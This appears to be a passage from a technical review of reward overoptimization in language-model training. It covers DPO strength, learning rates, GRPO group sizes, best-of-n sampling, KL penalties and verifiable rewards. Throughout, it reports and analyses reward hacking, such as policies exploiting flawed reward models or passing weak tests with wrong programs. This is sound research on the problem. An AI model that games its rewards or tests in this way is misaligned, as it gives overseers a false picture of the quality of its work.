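In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more conservative offline training led to more exploitation later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β (0.31, 1.00 and 2.38), where a larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each policy online against an ensemble of three reward models on grade-school math problems, using the share of correct answers as the true reward. Their measure of cumulative damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

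They describe this as a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05, but three settings are too few to reach that p-value. Three values can be ordered in six ways, and two of those orders give a perfect correlation (one increasing, one decreasing), so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/6, or 1/3. They derive a safe limit of β = 1.08 from a curve with three adjustable constants, fitted to three data points. Such a curve would fit almost any increasing values, and they acknowledge that the perfect fit is not strong evidence.

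The measurements don't support the proposed mechanism either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β lowers the policy's entropy, making its responses less varied, and that this narrower policy then finds the reward model's flaws faster. But the three policies had almost the same entropy after offline training (about 0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative one gained entropy during online training. In the derivation in the paper's appendix, entropy even rises with β, the opposite of what the proposed mechanism requires.

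The damage measure may explain the ordering. At each step, it divides the proxy reward and the true reward by their values at the start of online training, subtracts the scaled true reward from the scaled proxy reward, and adds up only the positive differences. In the least conservative run, the difference fell as low as −3 million. A run with no correct answers in its first evaluation would produce a number of that size, because the formula would divide its later accuracy by a tiny constant. Almost any later correct answer would make the difference hugely negative, and that step would count as zero damage. That run's low total of 31.1 may therefore reflect an unlucky starting measurement.

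β also set the strength of the penalty during online training, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the offline stage. Conservative offline training might still make later online training riskier, particularly if the two stages use different rewards. To test this, researchers would need more values of β, several runs at each value, the same online penalty in every run, and a damage measure that doesn't divide by a number near zero.

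## Do learning rate and epochs have limits of their own?

A training run can fail even with a perfect reward, because the updates are too large or the policy has seen the same prompts too often. A team that blames the reward for such a failure may make the reward more robust and get the same failure again.

### How the settings turn into KL

A standard approximation explains why KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in the PPO runs that Gao and colleagues did without a KL penalty. If training changes the policy's parameters by a small vector Δ, then

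KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the policy's probabilities react to each parameter. If T steps at learning rate η all point in the same direction, Δ is proportional to ηT, and KL grows with η²T². If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel, and KL grows only with η²T. The quadratic growth therefore suggests that the steps mostly pushed the same way.

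Suppose that 100 steps at some learning rate use 2 nats.

| Setting | KL if steps agree | KL if steps are random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 2 nats | 2 nats |
| 200 steps | 8 nats | 4 nats |
| 100 steps, doubled learning rate | 8 nats | 8 nats |
| 200 steps, doubled learning rate | 32 nats | 16 nats |

Real updates have a consistent part and a random part. A run with twice the learning rate and half the steps makes the same consistent progress, but its random part adds twice as much KL. A high learning rate therefore adds some KL without adding progress, even when training is stable.

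In the earlier example with invented numbers, a better reward model moved the reinforcement learning peak from 7.4 to 20 nats. If the quadratic rule holds that far, a team could reach the new peak with 65% more steps or a 65% higher learning rate. Only the first option is based on measurements. Gao and colleagues mostly kept PPO's default settings, and they warn that other settings might show different trends.

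The reward also affects how much KL each step adds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a policy moves slowly when the reward gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's responses. A reward model can therefore look safer at a given number of steps only because it has moved the policy less, so a fair comparison has to account for KL as well as step count.

"Epoch" has two meanings in reinforcement learning. In an epoch over the prompts, the policy generates new responses to prompts it has seen before. In a PPO epoch, PPO makes another pass over the same responses before collecting new ones. PPO clips these updates, so once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction, often 20%, further passes stop raising it. According to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), extra passes can shift learning toward solutions to which the policy assigns low probability, because the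 likely ones reach the limit first. Extra passes also slow training and can make it unstable.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves per batch but not how far it moves in total. Çağatan and Akgün tightened the clipping limit to 0.0001 in their 2.8-billion-parameter runs with an entropy bonus, and the policy still overoptimized.

### Failures that a perfect reward would not remove

A high learning rate can make updates unstable, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change and a large step can overshoot. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that PPO with a higher learning rate reached high accuracy sooner, but its accuracy fluctuated more and the policy's entropy fell faster.

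Samples become **stale** after several updates on one batch, because they came from an older version of the policy. The algorithm can reweight the responses by the ratio of new to old probability, but small changes compound. If every token in a 500-token response becomes 1% more probable, the whole response becomes about 145 times as probable. Even new samples can have this problem if the generation and training software compute different token probabilities. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions this fault.

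**Loss of entropy.** When all of a policy's responses look alike, comparing them teaches it little. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write code, first with a reward for its own confidence and then with a reward from unit tests. When they switched after 50 steps, 40 steps with the unit tests brought accuracy to 15.1%, close to the 15.4% from using unit tests throughout. Switching after 105 steps, when the responses had lost most of their variety, brought accuracy to only 12.0%. The damage isn't always lasting, since a policy trained for 105 steps on a different confidence reward recovered to 14.8%.

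After many epochs, a policy may have memorized the answers to its training prompts instead of learning a general method. Gao and colleagues call overfitting a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples.

### Telling the failures apart

With a perfect reward, the proxy always equals the true reward, so no optimizer failure can make them differ. The comparison has to use held-out prompts because memorization can raise both rewards on the training prompts.

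| Failure | Proxy reward on held-out prompts | True reward on held-out prompts | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward exploitation | Rises | Stalls or falls | A better reward prevents it at the same settings |
| Unstable updates | Drops or swings | Drops or swings | KL between consecutive policies jumps |
| Stale samples | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls | Fewer passes per batch prevent it |
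| Loss of entropy | Levels off | Levels off | Repeated samples are nearly identical |
| Memorized prompts | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls | Reward on training prompts keeps rising |

These failures can occur together, and one can cause another. Jin and colleagues tested confidence rewards, which directly favor low entropy. Entropy fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 within 100 steps under these rewards, while it was still 0.92 under the unit-test reward. Confidence kept rising as accuracy fell, so the loss of entropy in this case was a form of reward exploitation.

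Changing only the reward is a more direct test. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy with a weak grader and another with a strong grader, using the same settings and five epochs for both. On the separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked early at 0.293 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached its best observed score, 0.316, at the last checkpoint. The learning rate and number of epochs can't explain this difference.

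Çağatan and Akgün ran the opposite test, keeping the reward model and changing another part of training. With a KL penalty, consecutive policies stayed close even when the penalty was too weak to prevent overoptimization, so small policy updates don't rule out exploitation. With an entropy bonus, the distance between consecutive policies kept growing. Reversing the sign of the bonus at the same learning rate stopped overoptimization in the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the objective caused it. The reversal didn't produce a stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

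A team without a trusted measure of true reward can split its preference data in half and train one reward model for optimization and another for testing, as Lambert describes. This check misses any bias that both halves share. The test set also has to be large enough. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 examples changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. They put the grading criteria in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are without the criteria. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four of their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in reward from a panel of stronger models, whereas the training grader's reward peaked at or near the end of the run. The signal could help a team decide when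 to stop training, but it can't detect qualities that the criteria leave out.

### Peaks within a few epochs

Even one epoch can be too much in direct preference training. For the 2024 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. They tried seven KL penalty strengths and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the policies usually did best after a quarter of the first epoch. That timing is approximate because the researchers evaluated only four intermediate checkpoints.

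The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, and it is essentially their best-of-n curve. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't favor the reinforcement learning formula over the best-of-n one.

Memorization is only part of the reason for the early peaks. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the loss depends only on responses in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and annotators compared only the first two and disagreed about which was better. Once the loss reaches its minimum, it stays there as long as those two keep their relative probabilities, even if nearly all the probability moves to the third response. Further training can therefore favor untested responses without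 increasing the loss.

*From Evaluation to Optimisation* (Adnan, Srun and Kuhn, 2026) used reinforcement learning with GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to classify security weaknesses in Python code. The reward was higher when the predicted category was closer to the correct one in a standard taxonomy. The table gives the total penalty on a test set of 342 functions. Lower is better, and the untrained model scored 753.2.

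| Training examples | Group size | KL penalty | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | 4 epochs | 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | 8 | 0.04 | 690.6 | | 671.6 | 658.7 |
| 499 | 8 | 0.04 | 614.1 | | 609.7 | 624.1 |
| 499 | 8 | 0.02 | 584.3 | | 571.4 | |
| 499 | 16 | 0.04 | 570.1 | | 708.2 | |
| 499 | 16 | 0.02 | 546.2 | 543.1 | 642.1 | |

Adnan and colleagues write that every configuration improved for several epochs and then got worse, but their results show a decline in only three of the five. The other two were still improving when training stopped. The decline with group size 8 was only 14 points, less than the standard deviation of the untrained model's score between runs (39.5). The other two declines, of 138 and 99 points, are much harder to dismiss as random variation, and they occurred even though the researchers had cut the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.000002 for the later epochs.

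Because the test penalty measures the same thing as the reward, these declines look more like overfitting than reward exploitation. The policy may have memorized the training examples, or it may have learned their mix of weaknesses, which is different from the mix in the test set. Noisy labels in part of the training data may also have contributed. Distinguishing between these explanations would require held-out examples from the training distribution with carefully checked labels.

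Adnan and colleagues also chose the epoch and other settings by their scores on the test benchmark, so the best result, a 27.9% reduction in the penalty, is probably optimistic. The default settings, which they fixed without looking at test scores, reduced it by 8.3%. They trained each configuration only once, so the table can't establish a general limit on epochs.

### Would a better reward permit a higher learning rate?

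No published experiment appears to vary both the learning rate and the reward's robustness. Çağatan and Akgün varied the learning rate and the objective but kept the reward model fixed. Jin and colleagues ran the closest test, training with five different rewards and one or three PPO passes over each batch, all at a learning rate of 0.000001. Four of the rewards measured the model's confidence in different ways. The table gives accuracy on programming problems.

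| Reward | One pass | Three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 15.4% at the end | Peak 17.8% (step 90), end 17.7% |
| Self-certainty | Peak 15.2% (step 50), end 9.3% | Peak 14.8% (step 20), end 9.2% |
| Token entropy | Peak 16.6% (step 30), end 13.9% | Peak 15.8% (step 20), end 8.3% |
| Trajectory entropy | Peak 15.1% (step 50), end 13.9% | Peak 15.0% (step 20), end 13.2% |
| Probability disparity | Peak 15.0% (step 40), end 13.3% | Peak 15.3% (step 20), end 14.2% |

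The runs ended at different steps, so the peaks are easier to compare than the final values. With the confidence rewards, three passes moved the peak to an earlier step but hardly changed its height. The peak came after about 60 total passes instead of 30 to 50, so these rewards tolerated a similar total amount of optimization either way. With unit tests, accuracy did not clearly decline over about 300 passes and ended higher.

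This fits the idea that a better reward allows more optimization, but the three-pass run with unit tests also used a different clipping limit, which may explain part of its advantage. The difference in quality between unit tests and self-confidence is much larger than the difference between an ordinary reward model and a hardened one.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found a similar limit for rewards that a model computes from its own outputs. Its experiments varied the temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five such rewards. Careful tuning delayed failure but didn't remove its cause. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable ones failed after about 1,000 steps, or four epochs.

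The case for higher learning rates is therefore an inference. Adv-RM allowed more steps at a fixed learning rate, larger reward models moved the peak to a higher KL, and a higher learning rate reaches a given KL in fewer steps. So a more robust reward should tolerate a higher learning rate for the same number of steps, provided the updates remain stable. The learning rate at which updates become unstable depends on the model, batch size and algorithm as well as the reward, so doubling the safe number of steps doesn't necessarily double the safe learning rate.

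## How many samples can a reward bear?

Best-of-n with a larger n and GRPO with a larger group both sample more responses per prompt, but they depend on the reward differently. In best-of-n, errors at the very top of the reward's ranking matter more as n grows. At n = 100, half of the selected responses come from the top 0.7% of the starting policy's responses, as ranked by the reward. At n = 1,000, half come from the top 0.07%.

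GRPO trains on every response in the group. Each response gets an advantage,

(its reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

and the update makes responses with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. With a group of size G, the error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√G, so a larger group mainly makes the update less noisy.

### Group size in training

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game about combining given numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, groups of 4 samples gave higher accuracy than groups of 2, while groups of 8 added little. Larger groups also made training steadier and kept the policy closer to its starting point. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that averages the loss over tokens and omits the KL penalty, also benefited from larger groups, and with groups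 of 2 it drifted far from its starting policy and performed poorly.

Exploitation did occur in the study. With a weak KL penalty, GRPO produced very short answers, sometimes without any reasoning. The study attributes this to the way GRPO averages the loss within each response, which favors short ones, not to group size. Its experiments can't show how group size affects exploitation of a learned reward, because the reward came from a program that checked the answers and no group had more than 8 responses.

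Part of the benefit may also come from generating more responses per step. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) found that the learning rate and the split between prompts per step and responses per prompt can each change which training method looks better. *R³L* (2026) tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 with four training methods and found diminishing returns, with 8 as a practical compromise. In classical control tasks, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found that groups of 8 generally beat larger groups of up to 128. Those groups mixed unrelated episodes, so the result may not apply to responses to a single prompt.

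A larger group can still increase exposure to rare flaws. With a pass-or-fail reward, a group teaches the policy nothing if all its responses pass or all fail, which happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G,

where p is the share of responses that pass. Suppose the policy can't solve a problem, but 1% of its attempts pass by exploiting a flaw in the test. A group of 8 contains such a pass 7.7% of the time and a group of 64 contains one 47% of the time. By GRPO's formula, the average push toward the exploit grows about 2.6-fold, while the chance that best-of-n selects it grows sixfold. Larger groups are therefore less dangerous than a larger n, but they aren't harmless. In the GRPO runs by Adnan and colleagues, groups of 16 also got worse sooner than groups of 8, possibly because of overfitting.

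### Selecting with a learned verifier

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave an early example of best-of-n sampling lowering accuracy when n is too large. They trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to write solutions to grade-school math problems, sampled 100 solutions per training problem, and labeled each one by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a verifier of the same size to predict these labels. On test problems, accuracy rose with the number of solutions the verifier ranked, up to about 400, then fell. The researchers suggested that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They normally used 100 samples per test problem, which gave most of the benefit of 400 with a quarter of the compute.

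The figure of 400 is specific to that verifier and policy. A wide search helps only if the policy produces varied solutions. When Cobbe and colleagues trained the policy for more than a few epochs, single attempts kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was correct fell.

Only some reward errors cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that overscores every response by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged and does no harm at any n. Errors matter when they change which responses rank highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-n makes an undesirable behavior more common if it is overrepresented among the highest-scoring responses. A team can therefore learn more about a safe n by inspecting the highest-scoring 1% of responses than by measuring average accuracy.

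### Sampling until a test passes

Programmers often use a simpler procedure, in which a model writes programs until one passes a set of tests. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes. Suppose correct programs always pass. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability p, wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f, and otherwise rejected, in which case the model tries again. If the attempts are independent, these probabilities are the same every time, so the share of accepted programs that are correct is

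p / (p + (1 − p)f),

however many attempts the model makes. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the share is 69%. Halving f to 0.025 raises it to 82%.

After 50 attempts, the chance that the model has written at least one correct program would be 99.5%, but the ceiling would still be 69%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) makes this distinction between coverage, which keeps rising with more samples, and selection, which levels off. Tests that wrongly reject correct programs lower the ceiling further. If the tests in the example rejected half of the correct programs, the ceiling would drop from 69% to 53%.

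*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect on two coding benchmarks, using the original tests to accept programs and much more extensive tests to check whether they were correct. Weaker models solved fewer problems and also had a higher rate of false passes. Some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed the link between a model's accuracy and its false-pass rate on those two benchmarks and a third one.

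The ceiling alone doesn't make extra attempts harmful. They become harmful when returning a wrong program is worse than returning none. If a wrong program costs c times as much as a correct one is worth, another attempt is worthwhile only when

p > c(1 − p)f.

On a single problem, p doesn't change, so a team should either keep sampling or not start. Capping the number of attempts makes sense when the team doesn't know how hard the problem is. Easy problems produce a pass quickly, so a run of failures suggests the problem is hard, and a pass on a hard problem is more likely to be false.

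Stroebl and colleagues model this with easy and hard problems, using values they measured for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Easy problems make up 58% of the total. Llama solves them in 87% of attempts and hard ones in 13%. A wrong program passes 25% of the time. If a wrong program subtracts as much value as a correct one adds, their model implies the following average values per problem.

| False-pass rate | Value with 2 attempts | Value with unlimited attempts |
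|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 12.5% | 0.57 | 0.60 |

At the higher false-pass rate, two attempts are best. Halving the rate makes every further attempt worthwhile, computation aside, but about three quarters of the gain from halving the rate comes from better results with the same two attempts.

In their experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the main comparison. At lower penalties, it varied widely. With more attempts, the false-pass rate rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, so those models benefited from many more attempts. The researchers could not explain the difference.

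### Why a larger n eventually hurts

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a general account of why best-of-n gets worse. (Audrey Huang, the lead author, also led the work on χPO.) They compare best-of-n with a good policy that the team would like to match. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the starting policy, R the largest possible reward, and C a measure of how rare the good policy's responses are under the starting policy. If the good policy gives only correct answers and 10% of the starting policy's answers are correct, C is 10. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n falls short of the good policy by at most

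R × C × log(R/ε) / n + ε√n.

The part with C shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The part with ε√n grows because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as probable. The mean squared error on the selected responses can therefore be as large as nε², and its square root is ε√n.

Balancing the two parts, and ignoring logarithms, gives a best n that grows in proportion to (C/ε)^(2/3). Halving the reward model's error raises the best n by a factor of only 1.6, and raising it tenfold would take an error about 32 times smaller. The formula gives an upper limit on the shortfall, so the actual peak may be at a larger n. When answers are either right or wrong, the recommended n grows even more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/ε.

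An invented example shows the difference between the best n and the largest tolerable n. Suppose 10% of responses are good and score 0.8, one in 1,000 is worthless but scores 1.0, and the rest are mediocre and score 0.3. The table gives the share of prompts on which best-of-n returns a good response, both for this case and for one where only one in 10,000 responses is worthless.

| n | Worthless response 1 in 1,000 | Worthless response 1 in 10,000 |
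|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 65% |
| 45 | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |

The better reward moves the peak in quality only from about 45 samples to about 66. But the number of samples could rise to about 530 before quality fell back to the old peak's level.

In best-of-n, a larger n both finds more good responses and increases optimization pressure. The pessimistic sampler of Huang and colleagues separates these effects with a second setting, β:

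1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Give each response the weight max(0, (score − t)/β), choosing the threshold t so that the average weight is 1.
3. Go through the responses in order and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first accepted response.

The weights grow in proportion to the score, as with the χ² penalty in χPO, so an extreme score gives a response only a limited advantage. In the example with one worthless response in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.31 when β = 0.05. Mediocre responses get a weight of 0, good ones about 9.9 and worthless ones about 13.9. The sampler returns a good response 98.6% of the time however large n becomes, while best-of-n peaks at 94.8%.

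Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed β, the sampler's performance can't fall below a certain level as n increases, and that with the right β, it comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The right β depends on ε and C, which the team usually doesn't know, so the team still has to tune β. But it no longer has to worry that more computation will make the answers much worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also adds pessimism at the sampling stage, using methods drawn from curiosity-driven exploration and leaving the reward model unchanged.

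### Choosing less greedily

Soft best-of-n is another way to limit the pressure. It draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(βr), where r is the score. Here β is an inverse temperature. At β = 0, all n responses are equally likely, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if scores lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence is at most

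log(n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−βR))).

As n grows, this limit approaches βR. With βR = 2, the policy can never use more than 2 nats, while the usual formula for best-of-n gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

They also derive an upper limit on how far soft best-of-n falls short of the best policy. A low β makes the selection less sensitive to errors in the reward but wastes some of the reward's useful information. Ordinary best-of-n has the better guarantee when the reward is perfect, but soft best-of-n with a moderate β can have the better one when the reward is flawed. These guarantees are for worst cases, so they don't prove that soft selection gives better answers in any particular application.

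Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show how to find the best n or β from data. The team scores a set of responses with both the proxy reward and a trusted measure of quality. Let u be the share of responses that score lower than a given response on the proxy, and T(u) the average true quality at that rank. Best-of-n then has an average quality of

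∫ T(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1,

and the method, called HedgeTune, finds the n at which the slope of this expression is zero. The trusted measure can be too slow or expensive for everyday use, because the team needs it only for this calibration.

One test used a proxy reward that matched the true reward except among the top 5% of responses, where the relationship was reversed. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with a tuned β gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxy reward models trained on noisy labels, tuning found the peak in true reward when there was one. When the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, it was best not to optimize at all.

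Calibration gets harder as n grows. At n = 1,000, half of the selected responses come from the top 0.07%, which is only about seven responses in a calibration set of 10,000. An estimate that looks precise for n = 10 may therefore be useless for n = 1,000.

### Does a better scorer raise the useful n?

The most direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who used four reward models to choose among 8,192 answers to grade-school math problems. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single answer, so +10% would mean a rise from 50% to 55%. The results for the pessimistic sampler are for the best β they tried.

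| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | Mistral-7B, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, 8,192 samples gave worse results than one. With the others, 8,192 samples were still much better than one, and for some combinations of task, policy and reward model, accuracy never clearly declined as n grew. A better reward model can therefore make it safe to use thousands of samples. The table doesn't give the n at which accuracy peaked for each reward model, so we can't tell from it how much the best n rose with better reward models.

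The pessimistic sampler helped most with the weakest reward model. With ArmoRM and Mistral-7B, it lost about ten points of improvement. Huang and colleagues also found that best-of-n with a well-chosen n did about as well as their sampler on these tasks. So in practice, pessimism mostly protected against choosing too large an n and did not raise the best accuracy.

Aminian and colleagues saw a similar contrast when a 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. With the weaker reward model, Beaver, quality fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the fall. They report no such fall with the stronger reward model, ArmoRM. The two reward models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. A language model judged the responses, and its judgments may tend to agree with ArmoRM's scores.

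How much the optimal n increases depends on the highest scores wrong answers can get. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the top-scoring correct answer and the top-scoring wrong one. If both sets of scores are normally distributed but wrong answers' scores vary more, a wrong answer eventually wins as n grows, even if correct answers score higher on average.

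Suppose half of the answers are correct, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. If correct answers average 1.25 points higher, the top wrong answer's score catches up with the top correct answer's at about 200 samples. If a better scorer widens the gap to 1.62 points, this happens at about 2,000. If the scorer instead reduces the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1, it never happens. These results depend on the shape of the distributions' tails, where Aouad and colleagues found that even their gold scores departed from a normal distribution.

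The experiments so far don't settle whether such large shifts are common. Larger reward models and conservative ensembles seem to allow more samples, whereas PET's pessimistic reward improved the answers without moving the peak to a larger n. Better scorers have made thousands of samples safe in some settings, but nobody has established how many more samples a given improvement in the scorer makes worthwhile.

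## What do rewards checked by programs permit?

For mathematics and code, many developers have replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer or runs tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Length and a confident tone don't affect whether an answer matches the correct one, so if a more robust reward makes more optimization safe, this kind of training should tolerate far more optimization than training with a reward model.

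Rewards checked by programs can permit long training runs. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model called R1-Zero that was trained for 10,400 steps with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By contrast, many of the reward model runs described earlier peaked within a few hundred steps.

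Mathematics differs from helpfulness in more than how it is graded, so this is not a controlled comparison. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models, includes a more direct comparison. The researchers trained on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) at six strengths of the KL penalty, either with the answer check alone or with a reward model's score added to it. The answer check alone gave better test accuracy, and adding the score made the average over other benchmarks noisier.

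### Why some teams dropped the KL penalty

With a reward model, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to responses that the model scores accurately. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that a rule-based checker is accurate on any response the policy produces, "eliminating the concerns of distributional shift". Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero, which also saves the memory and computation the reference policy needs.

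*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, gives a different reason for dropping the penalty. A policy that learns to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so "this restriction is not necessary". That argument would apply even if the reward were easy to exploit. The paper doesn't measure what dropping the penalty contributed, and that change isn't among its listed improvements, which together raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%.

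A short calculation shows how much KL a policy needs under a pass-or-fail reward. Suppose the starting policy passes with probability p. The smallest change that makes it always pass is to drop the failing responses and multiply the probability of each passing one by 1/p, so the KL divergence is

log(1/p).

For a problem that the policy solves once in 1,000 attempts, this is 6.9 nats. With a penalty strength β of 0.04, the resulting penalty is 0.28, compared with a reward of 1. With β = 0.001, it is 0.007. In principle, then, the policy can still learn even under the stronger penalty.

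Real training uses far more KL than the minimum. If every token in a 10,000-token solution adds 0.01 nats, the total is 100 nats. The KL penalty is then 4 at β = 0.04 and 0.1 at β = 0.001. The larger penalty would outweigh the reward for a correct answer. This supports DAPO's argument against penalties of the usual strength, but not against very small ones.

The few direct tests also favor small penalties. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared the same two strengths. The weaker penalty did better on three of four groups of tasks, by 0.7 to 2.4 points, and slightly worse on the fourth. With the stronger one, the model produced long, often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and a penalty of just 0.0001 prevented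 it. The paper suggests that this may be specific to its spatial reasoning problems. On the Countdown number game, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* found that accuracy did not steadily rise or fall as the penalty got stronger.

### Long runs with a moving reference

The best evidence for keeping a penalty comes from a long run at NVIDIA. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions that a program can check. Without a penalty, the policy's entropy collapsed early. A penalty of 0.0001 reduced the problem, as did DAPO's higher limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability, and the final recipe used both. The researchers suggest that teams who dropped the penalty often started from base models, whereas their starting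 model could already reason step by step, so drifting from it could do more damage.

Training still became unstable late in the first of eight stages, when scores on held-out programming problems fell sharply. The researchers replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained policy, cleared the optimizer's stored state and resumed training with the same reward. Scores then improved again. Since the reward hadn't changed, the drop was probably an optimizer failure rather than exploitation of the reward. The researchers made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one helped.

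By the end, average accuracy had risen by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the starting model had failed even easy problems by putting its answers inside the wrong markers.

Resets make a penalty much less conservative than its strength suggests. Recall that the ideal policy under a KL penalty weights a response with reward r by e^(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, the next stage applies the same factor again. After i stages, the probability of a response y is proportional to

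π₀(y) × e^(i·r/β),

where π₀ is the original policy. A single stage with a penalty of β/i would have the same ideal policy. R1-Zero had a penalty of 0.001 and got a new reference every 400 steps, which makes 26 stages. If each had converged, the final policy would have been under the same pressure as with a fixed reference and a penalty of about 0.00004. With resets, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves and puts little limit on how far it goes.

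Limiting how fast the policy changes may be useful in itself. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in stage i. The schedule did better than a fixed penalty but worse than resets, although the schedule and resets have the same ideal policy. The paper attributes this to the moving reference, which keeps the policy near the good responses it found in the previous stage. These experiments used reward models, so the advantage may be different with rewards checked by programs.

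### Four hundred steps of preference rewards

R1-Zero's rewards covered only answers and format, and its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety but limited their use. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, explaining that more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking". An appendix plots a run in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, falls.

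DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses that differed clearly in quality. To limit length bias, it kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall. Despite these precautions, the developers still relied on a short run for protection.

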